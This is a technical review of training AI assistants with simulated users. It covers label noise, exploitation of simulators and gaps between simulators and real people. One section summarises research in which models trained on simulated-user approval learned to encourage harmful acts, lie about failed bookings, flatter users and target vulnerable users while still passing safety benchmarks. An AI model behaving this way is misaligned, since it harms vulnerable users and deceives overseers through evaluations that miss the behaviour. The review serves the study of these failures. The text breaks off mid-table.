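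The experiment also doesn't show what the agent learned. It may have learned to extract hints from the simulated customer, but Zeng and colleagues include no dialogue showing this when they discuss the experiment. The curves would look the same if the agent had instead lost skills that a predictable customer never required, such as checking an ambiguous answer. A developer could test this by counting how often the customer reveals something its instructions tell it to withhold, and checking whether this becomes more common during training. The paper reports no repeated runs at either temperature, and the agents never interacted with people.

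In the main result of *LOGIGEN*, the best agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for Qwen3-32B before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both tests and throughout training, and the temperature experiment showed that testing with the same simulated customer used in training can miss a loss of ability. The main run used a temperature of 1.0, the setting at which performance held up when GPT-4.1 played the customer. Most of the gain is therefore probably real, though a score with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have been more convincing.

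### What a low temperature does to the labels

A low temperature looks attractive for labelling branched pairs because it makes continuations more alike, so a developer needs fewer of them. It does this by making likely words more likely. If a model gives word $i$ the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the assistant asks a clarifying question, and at temperature 1.0 the simulated user's answer begins with "Sure" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it begins with "Sure" 98.3% of the time, so the simulated user almost never refuses.

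Suppose the conversation scores 0.9 if the user answers the question and 0.3 if the user refuses, while an immediate draft always scores 0.7. The table shows the value of asking the question at each temperature.

| Temperature | Value of the question | Standard deviation of one score | Better reply on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.29 | draft |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.08 | question |

At a temperature of 0.1, a single continuation nearly always gives the same label as the average. That label is wrong if people refuse as often as the simulated user does at 1.0. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces noise by replacing a varied population with its most typical member. The same setting could also harm an agent in training, because the agent would get almost no practice with users who refuse.

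Temperature 1.0 isn't necessarily right either. It reproduces the model's probabilities, which may differ from those of real users. If the model rarely plays an impatient user, few of the simulated users will be impatient. Zeng and colleagues call temperature an initial step and suggest using several underlying models, varied personas and users who interrupt.

*EAU* describes a simulated user that follows fixed rules with probability ε and is otherwise a language model. The rules always give the same response to the same situation. A controlling agent can adjust ε during training, along with the language model's temperature and persona instructions. The fixed rules give a clear training signal, but the model being trained could easily exploit them if they were used alone.

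For branched pairs, it seems better to keep the simulated users varied and reduce noise by averaging over more continuations or giving both branches the same persona in each repetition. Both methods keep the less common responses in the population.

### Simulated users who reward flattery and lies

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used the simulated user's approval as the score, whereas in *LOGIGEN* the simulated customer's opinion did not affect the score. In each round of training, simulated users talked to the current version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rated it, and the researchers then trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which is similar to DPO but uses individual good and bad examples instead of pairs.

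Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of the simulated users, and GPT-4o-mini rated conversations in the advice setting. The researchers deliberately made these users easy to influence. For example, a user seeking therapy gave a good rating if the model supported a harmful wish, and a user booking a ticket tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned an error.

| Setting | Assistant turns considered | What the model learned |
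|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | to encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | 2 | to claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | to agree strongly with even extreme opinions |

The original model had rarely done most of these things, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, even though the method had no special way to search for it. Random sampling occasionally produced a slightly more agreeable reply, and training reinforced such replies.

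Williams and colleagues then made most therapy users hard to influence. Even when only 2% were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with those users while responding appropriately to the rest. The users' background descriptions showed which ones were easily influenced, for instance by implying that they depended heavily on the chatbot. The model still learned to target these users when they weren't described as gullible.

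Averaging branched-pair labels over a realistic population of simulated users may therefore not protect a vulnerable minority. Suppose a harmful reply scores 0.4 higher than a safe one with 2% of users and 0.1 lower with everyone else. On average it scores 0.09 lower, so the labels favour the safe reply if nothing in the prefix reveals the kind of user. But if the prefix shows that the user is one of the 2%, the simulated users who fit that prefix all come from that group, and the label favours the harmful reply.

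The safeguards worked poorly:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed in ordinary examples of safe and unsafe replies, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on standard safety benchmarks.
- **Filtering conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful, using four versions of the procedure. Filtering often helped, though no version was best throughout. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking.
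- **Testing with public benchmarks.** With 2% of therapy users easily influenced, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they ran no experiments with people. Their results show how training changes a model when simulated users reward harmful replies, but are little evidence of how common such users are, because the researchers designed the simulated users to behave that way.

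Real users' ratings have since caused problems too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports on models trained to attract "Love" reactions. Messages that earned these reactions often included the phrase "bye, sending love!", and one model began to overuse it. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% before this training to 2.0% with moderate weight on the reactions and 2.8% with heavy weight. With heavy weight, the model sometimes repeated the word. This is much milder than encouraging theft, but the model had again learned a feature that accompanied good ratings instead of the quality they were meant to reflect.

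The better-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had contributed together. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI adds that these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The incident therefore doesn't show what the ratings would have done alone.

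Researchers have also begun to measure manipulation directly in people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or decisions. Some of the decisions had real stakes.

### Telling exploitation from a lack of practice

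An assistant that does well in training but badly with people may have exploited the simulator, exploited the judge, or had no practice with realistic users. The remedies differ, so a developer needs to know which happened. Two tests help distinguish these causes, and both must include the model as it was before training.

One test is to have a different judge score the finished conversations. If the trained model's advantage disappears, it had learned to satisfy the original judge. Another test is to keep the judge and run new conversations with a different simulator. If the model had exploited the original simulator, its gain will disappear or turn into a loss. If it only lacks practice with the new simulated users, it may score lower with them than with the old ones, but its scores with them shouldn't fall as training continues.

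A higher success rate with simulated users than with people isn't enough to show that a model exploited the simulator. *MIMESIS* reports that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4 to 84.4% with three frontier models as users. The experiment involved no training against those simulators, so the agent did better with them because they were easier to serve.

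Williams and colleagues' booking setting needs a different judge because the score is the simulated user's own rating. Ratings from real customers might not expose the model's lie about a failed booking, since they can't see the failure either. A program that checks whether the booking exists, like the database check in *LOGIGEN*, would catch the lie immediately.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has exploited its simulated user, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They trained a small assistant, Gemma-3-4B-IT, to help with documents and maths while Qwen2.5-7B played the user, then tested it with a much larger Qwen model as the user. On the document task, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference document, fell from 32.2 before training to 26.1, and the assistant's average output grew from 2,470 to 4,000 tokens. The same kind of training raised accuracy in maths from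 82.3% to 89.3%.

Wang and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators accept poor work and that assistants learn to exploit this. That can't fully explain the documents, because the training reward was also BLEU, which a user's approval wouldn't raise. BLEU would rise if the simulated user leaked passages of the reference document. Checking the simulated user's messages for such passages would show whether the assistant had learned to elicit them.

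With a simulator trained by imitation, BLEU rose to 34.6 instead. However, that simulator had learned to imitate the same large Qwen model that played the test user, so the result shows that practice with a similar user helps but doesn't show that the trained simulator behaved more like a person.

### Offline DPO and repeated rounds

In both *LOGIGEN* and the study by Williams and colleagues, the model learned repeatedly from its effect on the simulated user. In offline DPO, the model can't try a new reply and see how the simulator responds, so it can't search for weaknesses in the simulator that the original replies didn't expose. It can still learn any bias in the labels, such as the preference for flattery in the opening example.

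Over repeated rounds of training, a model with a rare habit can generate the examples that reinforce it. Suppose one reply in 100 is flattering, the developer compares two replies at each of 10,000 prefixes, and each round multiplies the odds of flattery by five.

| Round | Flattering replies before training | Pairs that compare a flattering reply with a plain one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 198 |
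| 2 | 4.8% | 915 |
| 3 | 20% | 3,220 |

After the third round, 56% of replies are flattering. The later rounds also contain many varieties of flattery, so the labels can show which ones work best on this simulator. A single offline dataset would have contained only the 198 pairs, most of them with the mild flattery the original model produced.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Their reproduction of CollabLLM with offline DPO raised BLEU only from 32.2 to 33.1 and left maths accuracy at 82.3%. The offline model had neither the large loss on documents nor the gain in maths. The reward and the training algorithm also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the repeated interaction.

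Branching gives some protection that training on whole conversations lacks. If the assistant already knows how to extract hints later in a conversation, it can do so in both branches, and much of the benefit cancels out when they are compared. But a reply that makes the extraction easier still wins the comparison. Williams and colleagues' model also learned harmful behaviour in settings that scored a single reply, so exploitation doesn't require a plan over many turns.

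How far training can move the model also depends on the reference model. Zeng and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero in their main run, whereas DPO's β limits how far the labels can move the model from its reference. That limit is weaker if the developer makes the latest model the new reference in every round, as REFUEL does. In the flattery example, three rounds that each raise the odds fivefold multiply the original odds by 125, even though each round's model stays fairly close to the previous one.

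A developer who uses repeated rounds should therefore keep at least one simulator out of training. After each round, the old and new models can answer the same prefixes, and the held-out simulator can continue both branches. When the new model's replies stop beating the old model's, further training is probably teaching it only about the training simulator. In *LOGIGEN*'s retail tasks, a similar check with GPT-4.1 would have stopped the low-temperature run around step 600 or 700.

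Testing with a held-out simulator can reveal that a model exploits its training simulator only if the two simulators don't share the trait being exploited. In *MIMESIS*, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rates with the three frontier simulators were within two points of each other, and all were about 20 points above its rate with people. If a model learned to exploit a trait these simulators share, a test with any of them would miss it.

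## Testing simulator-trained assistants on real people

A test with people can expose a habit that works on every simulator but fails with real users, yet few developers have run one with enough participants. UserRL, a system that trains assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning, reported a study of only five people, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). The most informative test so far is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained several assistants that differed only in the simulated user used for training, then had 283 people compare two of them with each other and with the untrained model.

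### Four simulated users

All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table names each assistant after the simulator it trained with.

| Assistant | Simulated user |
|---|---|
| Basic | The chat model, prompted to act as a user, writes every message. |
| Openings | A real WildChat user's message opens the conversation, and the prompted model writes the rest. |
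| Persona | As for the openings assistant, but the prompt describes a randomly chosen kind of user, such as an impatient one or one who makes many typing errors. |
| WildChat | A real message opens the conversation, and a version of the model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages writes the rest. |

The prompt for the basic simulator came from CollabLLM. Every simulated user also had a hidden goal, a short summary of what the original WildChat user wanted.

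The assistants all began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, and two language-model judges then scored its helpfulness from 0 to 10. Training used GRPO, with groups of five conversations for the same task. In the persona runs, all five conversations had the same persona, so that a good reply wouldn't score badly just because the user was impatient. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

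### What the participants chose

Suh and colleagues asked each participant to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
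|---|---|---|
| Basic against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| WildChat against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| WildChat against basic | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Ties count as half a win. The intervals come from resampling whole conversations, because one person's choices are likely to resemble each other.

People therefore noticed no improvement from training with the basic role-playing simulator, although it had raised the judges' average score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The WildChat assistant did better, but only modestly, since people still favoured the untrained model about 42% of the time. Participants often described the WildChat assistant's replies as more personal and attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long or too literary. They praised the basic assistant's complete, tidy drafts but complained that it was stiff and relied on bullet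 points.

The study's format is less suited to measuring long-term benefits. At each turn, participants chose between two replies without seeing where either would lead, much like the annotators who favour a finished essay over a question about its readers, so a question could win only if the participant already saw why it was useful. Both assistants then continued the conversation from the winning reply, so the losing assistant also benefited from whatever that reply had achieved. The win rates measure which replies people preferred in real conversations, but not which assistant, used alone, would have helped them write the better text.

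Real people also tested only the simplest of the three role-playing designs. Its simulator wrote its own opening messages, while the WildChat assistant's training conversations began with real ones. Some of the WildChat assistant's advantage may therefore come from the openings rather than from fine-tuning the simulator.

### WildBench and the effect of real opening messages

An automatic test, WildBench, covered all the assistants and gives an idea of how much the openings matter. It consists of 1,024 held-out conversations with WildChat users, each cut off before the assistant's last reply. The assistant being tested writes that reply, and three language models that took no part in training check it against about 11 requirements specific to the conversation. The last row below is for an assistant trained without a simulator. Win rates have intervals of about 2.7 points either way.

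| Assistant | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | – |
| Basic | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| WildChat | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Single-turn, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The WildChat assistant scored 7.9 points higher than the basic one on requirements met. Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of that difference and personas for another 1.1. The remaining 3.8 points are the gap between the best role-playing design and the fine-tuned simulator. If people's preferences followed the same pattern, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator that used real openings and personas would have done noticeably better in the user study than the basic assistant did.

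The WildChat assistant's lead over the basic one was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2), and the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. The participants in the user study were all writing, which is the kind of task where a better simulator seems to help most, so the benefit across a typical mix of requests could be smaller.

WildBench also gives the fine-tuned simulator an advantage, because its tasks come from the same population of users that the simulator learned to imitate. The people in the user study came from Prolific, a recruitment site, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the training works on people outside that population.

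Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once, so their intervals account for the choice of test conversations but not for differences between training runs. When they repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the results fell in the same order. That assistant met 33.5% of requirements before training and 36.1%, 37.8%, 39.1% and 42.9% after training with the four simulators.

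A later experiment found a much smaller difference. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* used the same benchmark and the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, with real opening messages for both kinds of simulator. Satisfaction rose from 28.8% before training to 39.8% with a prompted simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. That gap is 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points between the small openings and WildChat assistants. The paper calls its findings consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, but they agree in direction and not in size.

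One possible reason is that these simulators had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. The judge also rated the assistant at every turn instead of once per conversation. With this training, even the prompted simulator improved the assistant by 11 points, compared with 4.3 for the small openings assistant. Training with a role-playing simulator isn't necessarily ineffective, at least by this measure, but the paper didn't test its assistants on people.

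### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues also asked whether a larger model would make a better simulated user. They replaced the model behind the persona simulator with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on WildChat.

| Simulator | Requirements the assistant met |
|---|---|
| Persona role-play, Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% |
| Persona role-play, Qwen3-14B | 57.5% |
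| Persona role-play, Qwen3-32B | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8% |

They conclude that scaling helps fine-tuned simulators but gives no significant gain for role-playing ones, and suggest that this difference is fundamental. Their plausible explanation is that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but not more like a typical person, while a larger model trained on real messages predicts them better.

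Their own results support a weaker conclusion. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-playing simulator beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons (±2.7 points), which just excludes a tie. For fine-tuned simulators, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters gave a win rate of 56.8%, and going from 7 to 14 billion gave 51.9%, which doesn't exclude a tie. With one training run for each simulator, these figures are too close to show a fundamental difference.

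The better-supported result is that using a larger simulator didn't make up for not fine-tuning it on human data. The assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator won 57.4% of comparisons against the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-playing simulator.

### Training on real prefixes without a simulator

The strongest competitor to the WildChat assistant was trained without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues cut recorded WildChat conversations before each assistant turn, had this competitor write only the next reply, and gave that reply to the same judges. This method needs less compute because it generates no later turns. In the runs with a simulator, the simulated user alone used two of the eight GPUs.

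On WildBench, this single-turn assistant beat all three role-playing versions and about matched the WildChat assistant, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. Training with a role-playing simulator may therefore produce a worse assistant than having a judge score replies to real conversations.

However, WildBench favours the assistant trained on single turns, because that training and the test both involve writing one reply to a recorded conversation. WildBench can't reward a question that improves the conversation later. When both assistants held whole conversations with simulated users, the WildChat assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, depending on the simulator. Its lead was 1.9 points with a simulator that neither assistant had encountered before. Looking ahead seems to have helped a little, but people never compared these two assistants, so it isn't clear whether they would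 notice the difference.

### Each assistant with every simulator

As the previous section recommended, Suh and colleagues tested each of their assistants with simulators that had not been used to train it. The same judges used in training scored the assistants from 0 to 100. The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on a later set of conversations and was not used to train any of the assistants.

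| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Basic | Openings | Persona | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| With real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, where every assistant has the same simulated user, because some simulated users are harder to serve than others. The basic assistant's score falls from 88.5 with its own simulator to 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, but the untrained assistant's score also falls, from 68.5 to 60.9. About half of the basic assistant's 15.6-point drop could therefore come from the harder user. The WildChat assistant leads the basic one by only 0.2 points in the first row, but by 9.6 points in the fourth.

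Suh and colleagues suggest that the role-play-trained assistants had adapted to a narrow range of behaviour specific to their simulators. The assistants could have been exploiting their simulators, or they could have lacked practice with other users. The scores fit a lack of practice better. The basic assistant scored 20.0 points higher than the untrained one with its own simulator, and still scored 12.0 points higher with the fine-tuned simulator. If it had relied mainly on tricks that worked only on its own simulator, most of the gain should have disappeared.

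The openings and persona assistants also did progressively better with the fine-tuned simulator, although the same chat model had played their users. More varied practice would have this effect, but more varied users are also harder to exploit, so the improvement doesn't settle the question.

Suh and colleagues report scores only for the finished assistants. A developer could learn more by also testing saved versions of the basic assistant from different stages of training, because the sign of exploitation in *LOGIGEN* was a score that fell as training continued.

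They report that the WildChat assistant's lead over the openings assistant grew with the length of the conversation when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but hardly changed with the role-playing user. They think the openings assistant fell further behind as it faced more messages of a kind it hadn't practised on. This may be right, but they compared conversations of different lengths, and the simulated user partly determines the length, so the long conversations may be the ones in which the assistant was already doing badly.

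The same two judges scored both training and this test, so the table can't show whether the basic assistant had merely learned to write what they score highly. That would help explain why its gains disappeared with people, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people did prefer the WildChat assistant, which trained with the same judges. Cooperative simulated users may also let an assistant earn high marks with polished but generic drafts.

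Suh and colleagues propose testing across simulators as a practical substitute for testing on people. In their own study, the table correctly places the WildChat assistant above the basic one. But every row also places the basic assistant about 12 points or more above the untrained model, and people saw no difference between those two. *MIMESIS* offers similar evidence for agents. Those trained with its simulator, which had learned from human conversations, beat those trained with GPT-5.5 when any of nine unfamiliar models played the user. This makes it less likely that the agents won through simulator-specific tricks, but it doesn't show how much better they would be with people.

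### Why CollabLLM's user study was more positive

Wu and colleagues also trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, and participants in their study rated the assistant above the untrained model. Suh and colleagues used the same role-playing prompt and much of the same study procedure but found no benefit. The two experiments differed in many other ways.

| | CollabLLM | Basic assistant |
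|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini, with a finished article or problem as the goal | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a short summary of the user's aim |
| Training tasks | Documents, coding and maths | Open-ended WildChat requests |
| Reward | Task score, interactivity and a penalty for length, averaged over short continuations | Helpfulness of the whole conversation |
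| Algorithm | DPO or PPO | GRPO |
| Baselines in the human study | Untrained model, and the same model prompted to ask questions | Untrained model |
| Human test | One assistant per person, rated from 1 to 10 | Two assistants side by side, with a choice at every turn |

Chance may explain part of the conflict. If ratings are normally distributed, CollabLLM's 17.6-point lead in "very good" document ratings corresponds to winning about 62% of direct comparisons with the untrained model, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 74%. This overlaps with the range of 46.5% to 54.9% for the basic assistant, so a small real benefit would fit both studies.

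If the difference is real, the reward is the most likely reason for it. Suh and colleagues took their marking scheme from Wu and colleagues' helpfulness judge, which CollabLLM had used only as a comparison. In the example at the start, that judge scored immediate code above a question about what the user wanted. CollabLLM's own reward gave such questions higher scores, so the two assistants would have learned different habits even with an identical simulated user. The null result is therefore weak evidence about CollabLLM's full method, since Suh and colleagues tested its simulator prompt with a different reward.

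The simulated users' hidden goals could also matter. An assistant may learn more about using what it is told by practicing with a user who can answer questions from a finished article than with one who has only a short summary. CollabLLM's document task also resembled the writing that its participants did, whereas the basic assistant had trained on all kinds of requests.

The human tests measured different things too. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout and rated the finished document, so their ratings could reflect whether an early question had helped. In the later study, participants would have had to prefer the same question to another reply straight away. But people who see two replies side by side can notice differences that separate groups of raters might miss, and Suh and colleagues' intervals are narrower.

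The algorithm and the size of the assistant are less convincing explanations, because people noticed an improvement when GRPO was used to train the 3-billion-parameter model with the fine-tuned simulated user. A larger model might still have gained more from the basic simulator, because it can make better use of a user's answers.

Both studies compared their trained assistant with the untrained model, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain their conflicting results. CollabLLM's average ratings were only slightly above those of the model prompted to ask questions. Suh and colleagues had no such baseline, so developers can't tell whether a better prompt would have produced much of the WildChat assistant's gain.

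To separate the main explanations, researchers could train copies of one model with each combination of the two rewards and two kinds of simulator, then test all four versions in separate conversations with people.

### Short continuations from real prefixes

These results apply directly only to small assistants and English conversations, and the evidence from real people covers only writing. Suh and colleagues chose writing because it requires no specialist knowledge and people are less likely to share private information. A much larger assistant may already handle the follow-up messages that a 3-billion-parameter model has to learn to handle.

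The experiments also rewarded whole conversations, not branched pairs. A poor simulator might distort labels from branched pairs less, because errors that affect both branches equally cancel out, but it would still mistrain the assistant on replies that people and simulated users react to differently. No one appears to have compared the two kinds of simulator on branched pairs and then tested the resulting assistants on people.

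As a next step, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real prefix at any turn and simulating only a few more turns, which is close to a branched design. Their current method already starts from a real opening message. Their fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its messages may become less realistic as training changes the assistant. Each odd message moves the conversation further from the simulator's training data, which makes the next message less reliable. Simulating fewer turns gives these errors less time to build up.

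They acknowledge that an assistant that sees only one or two simulated turns may not learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation, and they suggest adapting the length of the continuations. Because real prefixes contain another assistant's mistakes, a developer might mix them with the model's own prefixes. The developer might also occasionally collect new human conversations to retrain the simulator.

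Any test of this proposal should include a version with no simulated turns. That version has already matched the WildChat assistant on WildBench, so short continuations would have to do better to be worth generating.

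## How simulated users differ from people, and attempts to correct them

Shorter continuations give a simulated user less time to drift from realistic behaviour, but even its first message can favour the wrong branch. Being too polite in both branches may do no harm, but volunteering every detail can bias the comparison because it helps a reply that asked no questions more than it helps one that did.

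In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and had 31 simulators play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. They compared the people with the simulators on communication style, how much information each gave at once, how each handled uncertainty and clarification, and how each reacted when something went wrong.

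The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, with a maximum of 77.8%. The rate was below 63.6% with the four simulators that developers had fine-tuned to resemble people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble with complex role-playing instructions. On an overall index of similarity from 0 to 100, separate groups of participants scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

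### Volunteered details and patient answers

In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier gave their name and postcode as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, put the item, the order number and the refund method into one message and finished in three turns. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. These figures slightly exaggerate the difference, because the first two messages make up a larger share of a shorter conversation.

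A simulated user who volunteers details favours an immediate draft, while one who answers every question patiently favours asking. In the essay example, suppose the essay scores 0.9 if the assistant learns who the readers are and 0.4 if it doesn't. The user mentions the readers unprompted with probability $v$ and answers a question about them with probability $a$, and the question costs $c$ in time and annoyance. The question is then better than the draft by

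$$\Delta = 0.5\,(a-v)-c$$

The figures below are invented.

| User | $v$ | $a$ | $c$ | Value of the draft | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Simulated user who volunteers more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Simulated user who is more patient | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulated user with both habits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

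The label reverses when the simulated user volunteers information. It stays correct in this example when the simulated user is patient, but only because real people answer the question fairly often. If they answered three times in ten, the question would be worth 0.45 and the draft would be better, yet the question would still score higher with the patient simulated user.

Correcting only one of the two habits can make the labels worse, because they have opposite effects. CollabLLM's prompt tells the simulated user to be vague at first, which limits how much information the user volunteers but doesn't make it less willing to answer questions. That may be one reason CollabLLM learned to ask for clarification even when a question was already clear.

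We can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' participants how often people ignore questions or walk away, because the participants were recruits playing a part and had a reason to finish the task that a real customer may not have.

### Politeness, errors and certainty

GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, while people did so in 15.3% of theirs. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. It changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, for example by offering an email address instead of an order number, compared with 8.4% for people. People used more accusatory language than GPT-4o did.

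In one airline task, a person whose agent had found the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just identified as a different trip. A simulated user like this favours replies that guess over replies that check first, because the assistant loses little by guessing wrong. However, Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, and their counts cover all of a user's messages, not only those that follow an error.

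Simulated users can also be too critical, as when frontier models objected to a false claim about commas that a real learner had accepted. They may notice more errors than people do but react to them more calmly. If so, labels would penalize hidden errors too heavily and obvious ones too lightly.

Simulators differ in how certain they sound. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, which should favour replies that offer guidance or ask for confirmation. UserLM-8b did so in only 3.0%, and used phrases such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. This certainty should favour replies that act immediately.

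A simulator with an unrealistic style can still produce realistic outcomes. GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores for communication style among the 16 simulators that the paper describes in most detail. Yet when Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o were the closest to its rates with people. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between separate groups of people. GPT-4o's politeness apparently had little effect on whether the agent completed the task. It could matter more if a language model reads the conversation and treats a polite user as satisfied.

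### Missing and invented behaviour

A simulator can match real users on average and still never imitate some kinds of user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) checked for this using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They gave 24 simulators the goals of the original users and had a language model describe how each real or simulated user behaved. They then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

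Two sets of real users with similar goals had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, where zero means the two distributions are identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the prompted simulators, had a divergence from real users of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing.

On coding, Gemini reproduced users who asked for alternatives, rejected solutions and pointed out errors. It did not reproduce terse users who gave orders and treated the exchange as a transaction. It also generated users with no real counterpart, who were very enthusiastic and often said thanks, hello and goodbye.

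When simulated users are never terse, long explanations probably look better than they are, because none of those users is in a hurry. Simulated users' invented thanks also favour whichever reply prompts them, if the judge takes thanks as a sign of success. Real users seldom thank the assistant. In the WildChat data used in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Gemini 3.1 Pro classed only 1.26% of user reactions as praise and 14.15% as criticism.

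Part of the measured gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users had talked to older ChatGPT models, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, and people might also be friendlier to a better assistant. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't account for this, because both sets had talked to ChatGPT. The ranking of simulators is more reliable, since they all talked to the same assistant.

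### Long search requests and sound judgments

In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search system. A prompted simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for the human reference. It wrote complete requests, while the human messages relied on what came earlier in the conversation.

This made searching look too easy. In a test on 116 turns, searches using the human messages found a relevant passage 14% of the time, compared with 57% for the simulator's messages. Using such a simulator favours replies that search immediately over replies that first ask what the user means. The human messages aren't ordinary search traffic, though, because the organizers of a research competition wrote them.

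The same system was much better at judging results than at writing like a user. Zerhoudi and colleagues had it rank 12 search systems by the relevance of their results, then compared its rankings with those from human assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, was 0.66 on one year's data and 0.91 on the next two. This means the rankings agreed on about 55 and 63 of the 66 pairs, respectively. Removing the simulated user's persona didn't reduce the agreement.

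But two replies from the same assistant may differ much less than those 12 systems do. Among the six closest systems in the first year, τ was only 0.33, which could be due to chance. Each ranking also averaged over at least 45 turns, so the agreement may not extend to single judgments.

### More realistic prompts

The simplest correction is to describe real users' habits in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on the subset of 50 tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors.

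| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Realistic prompt |
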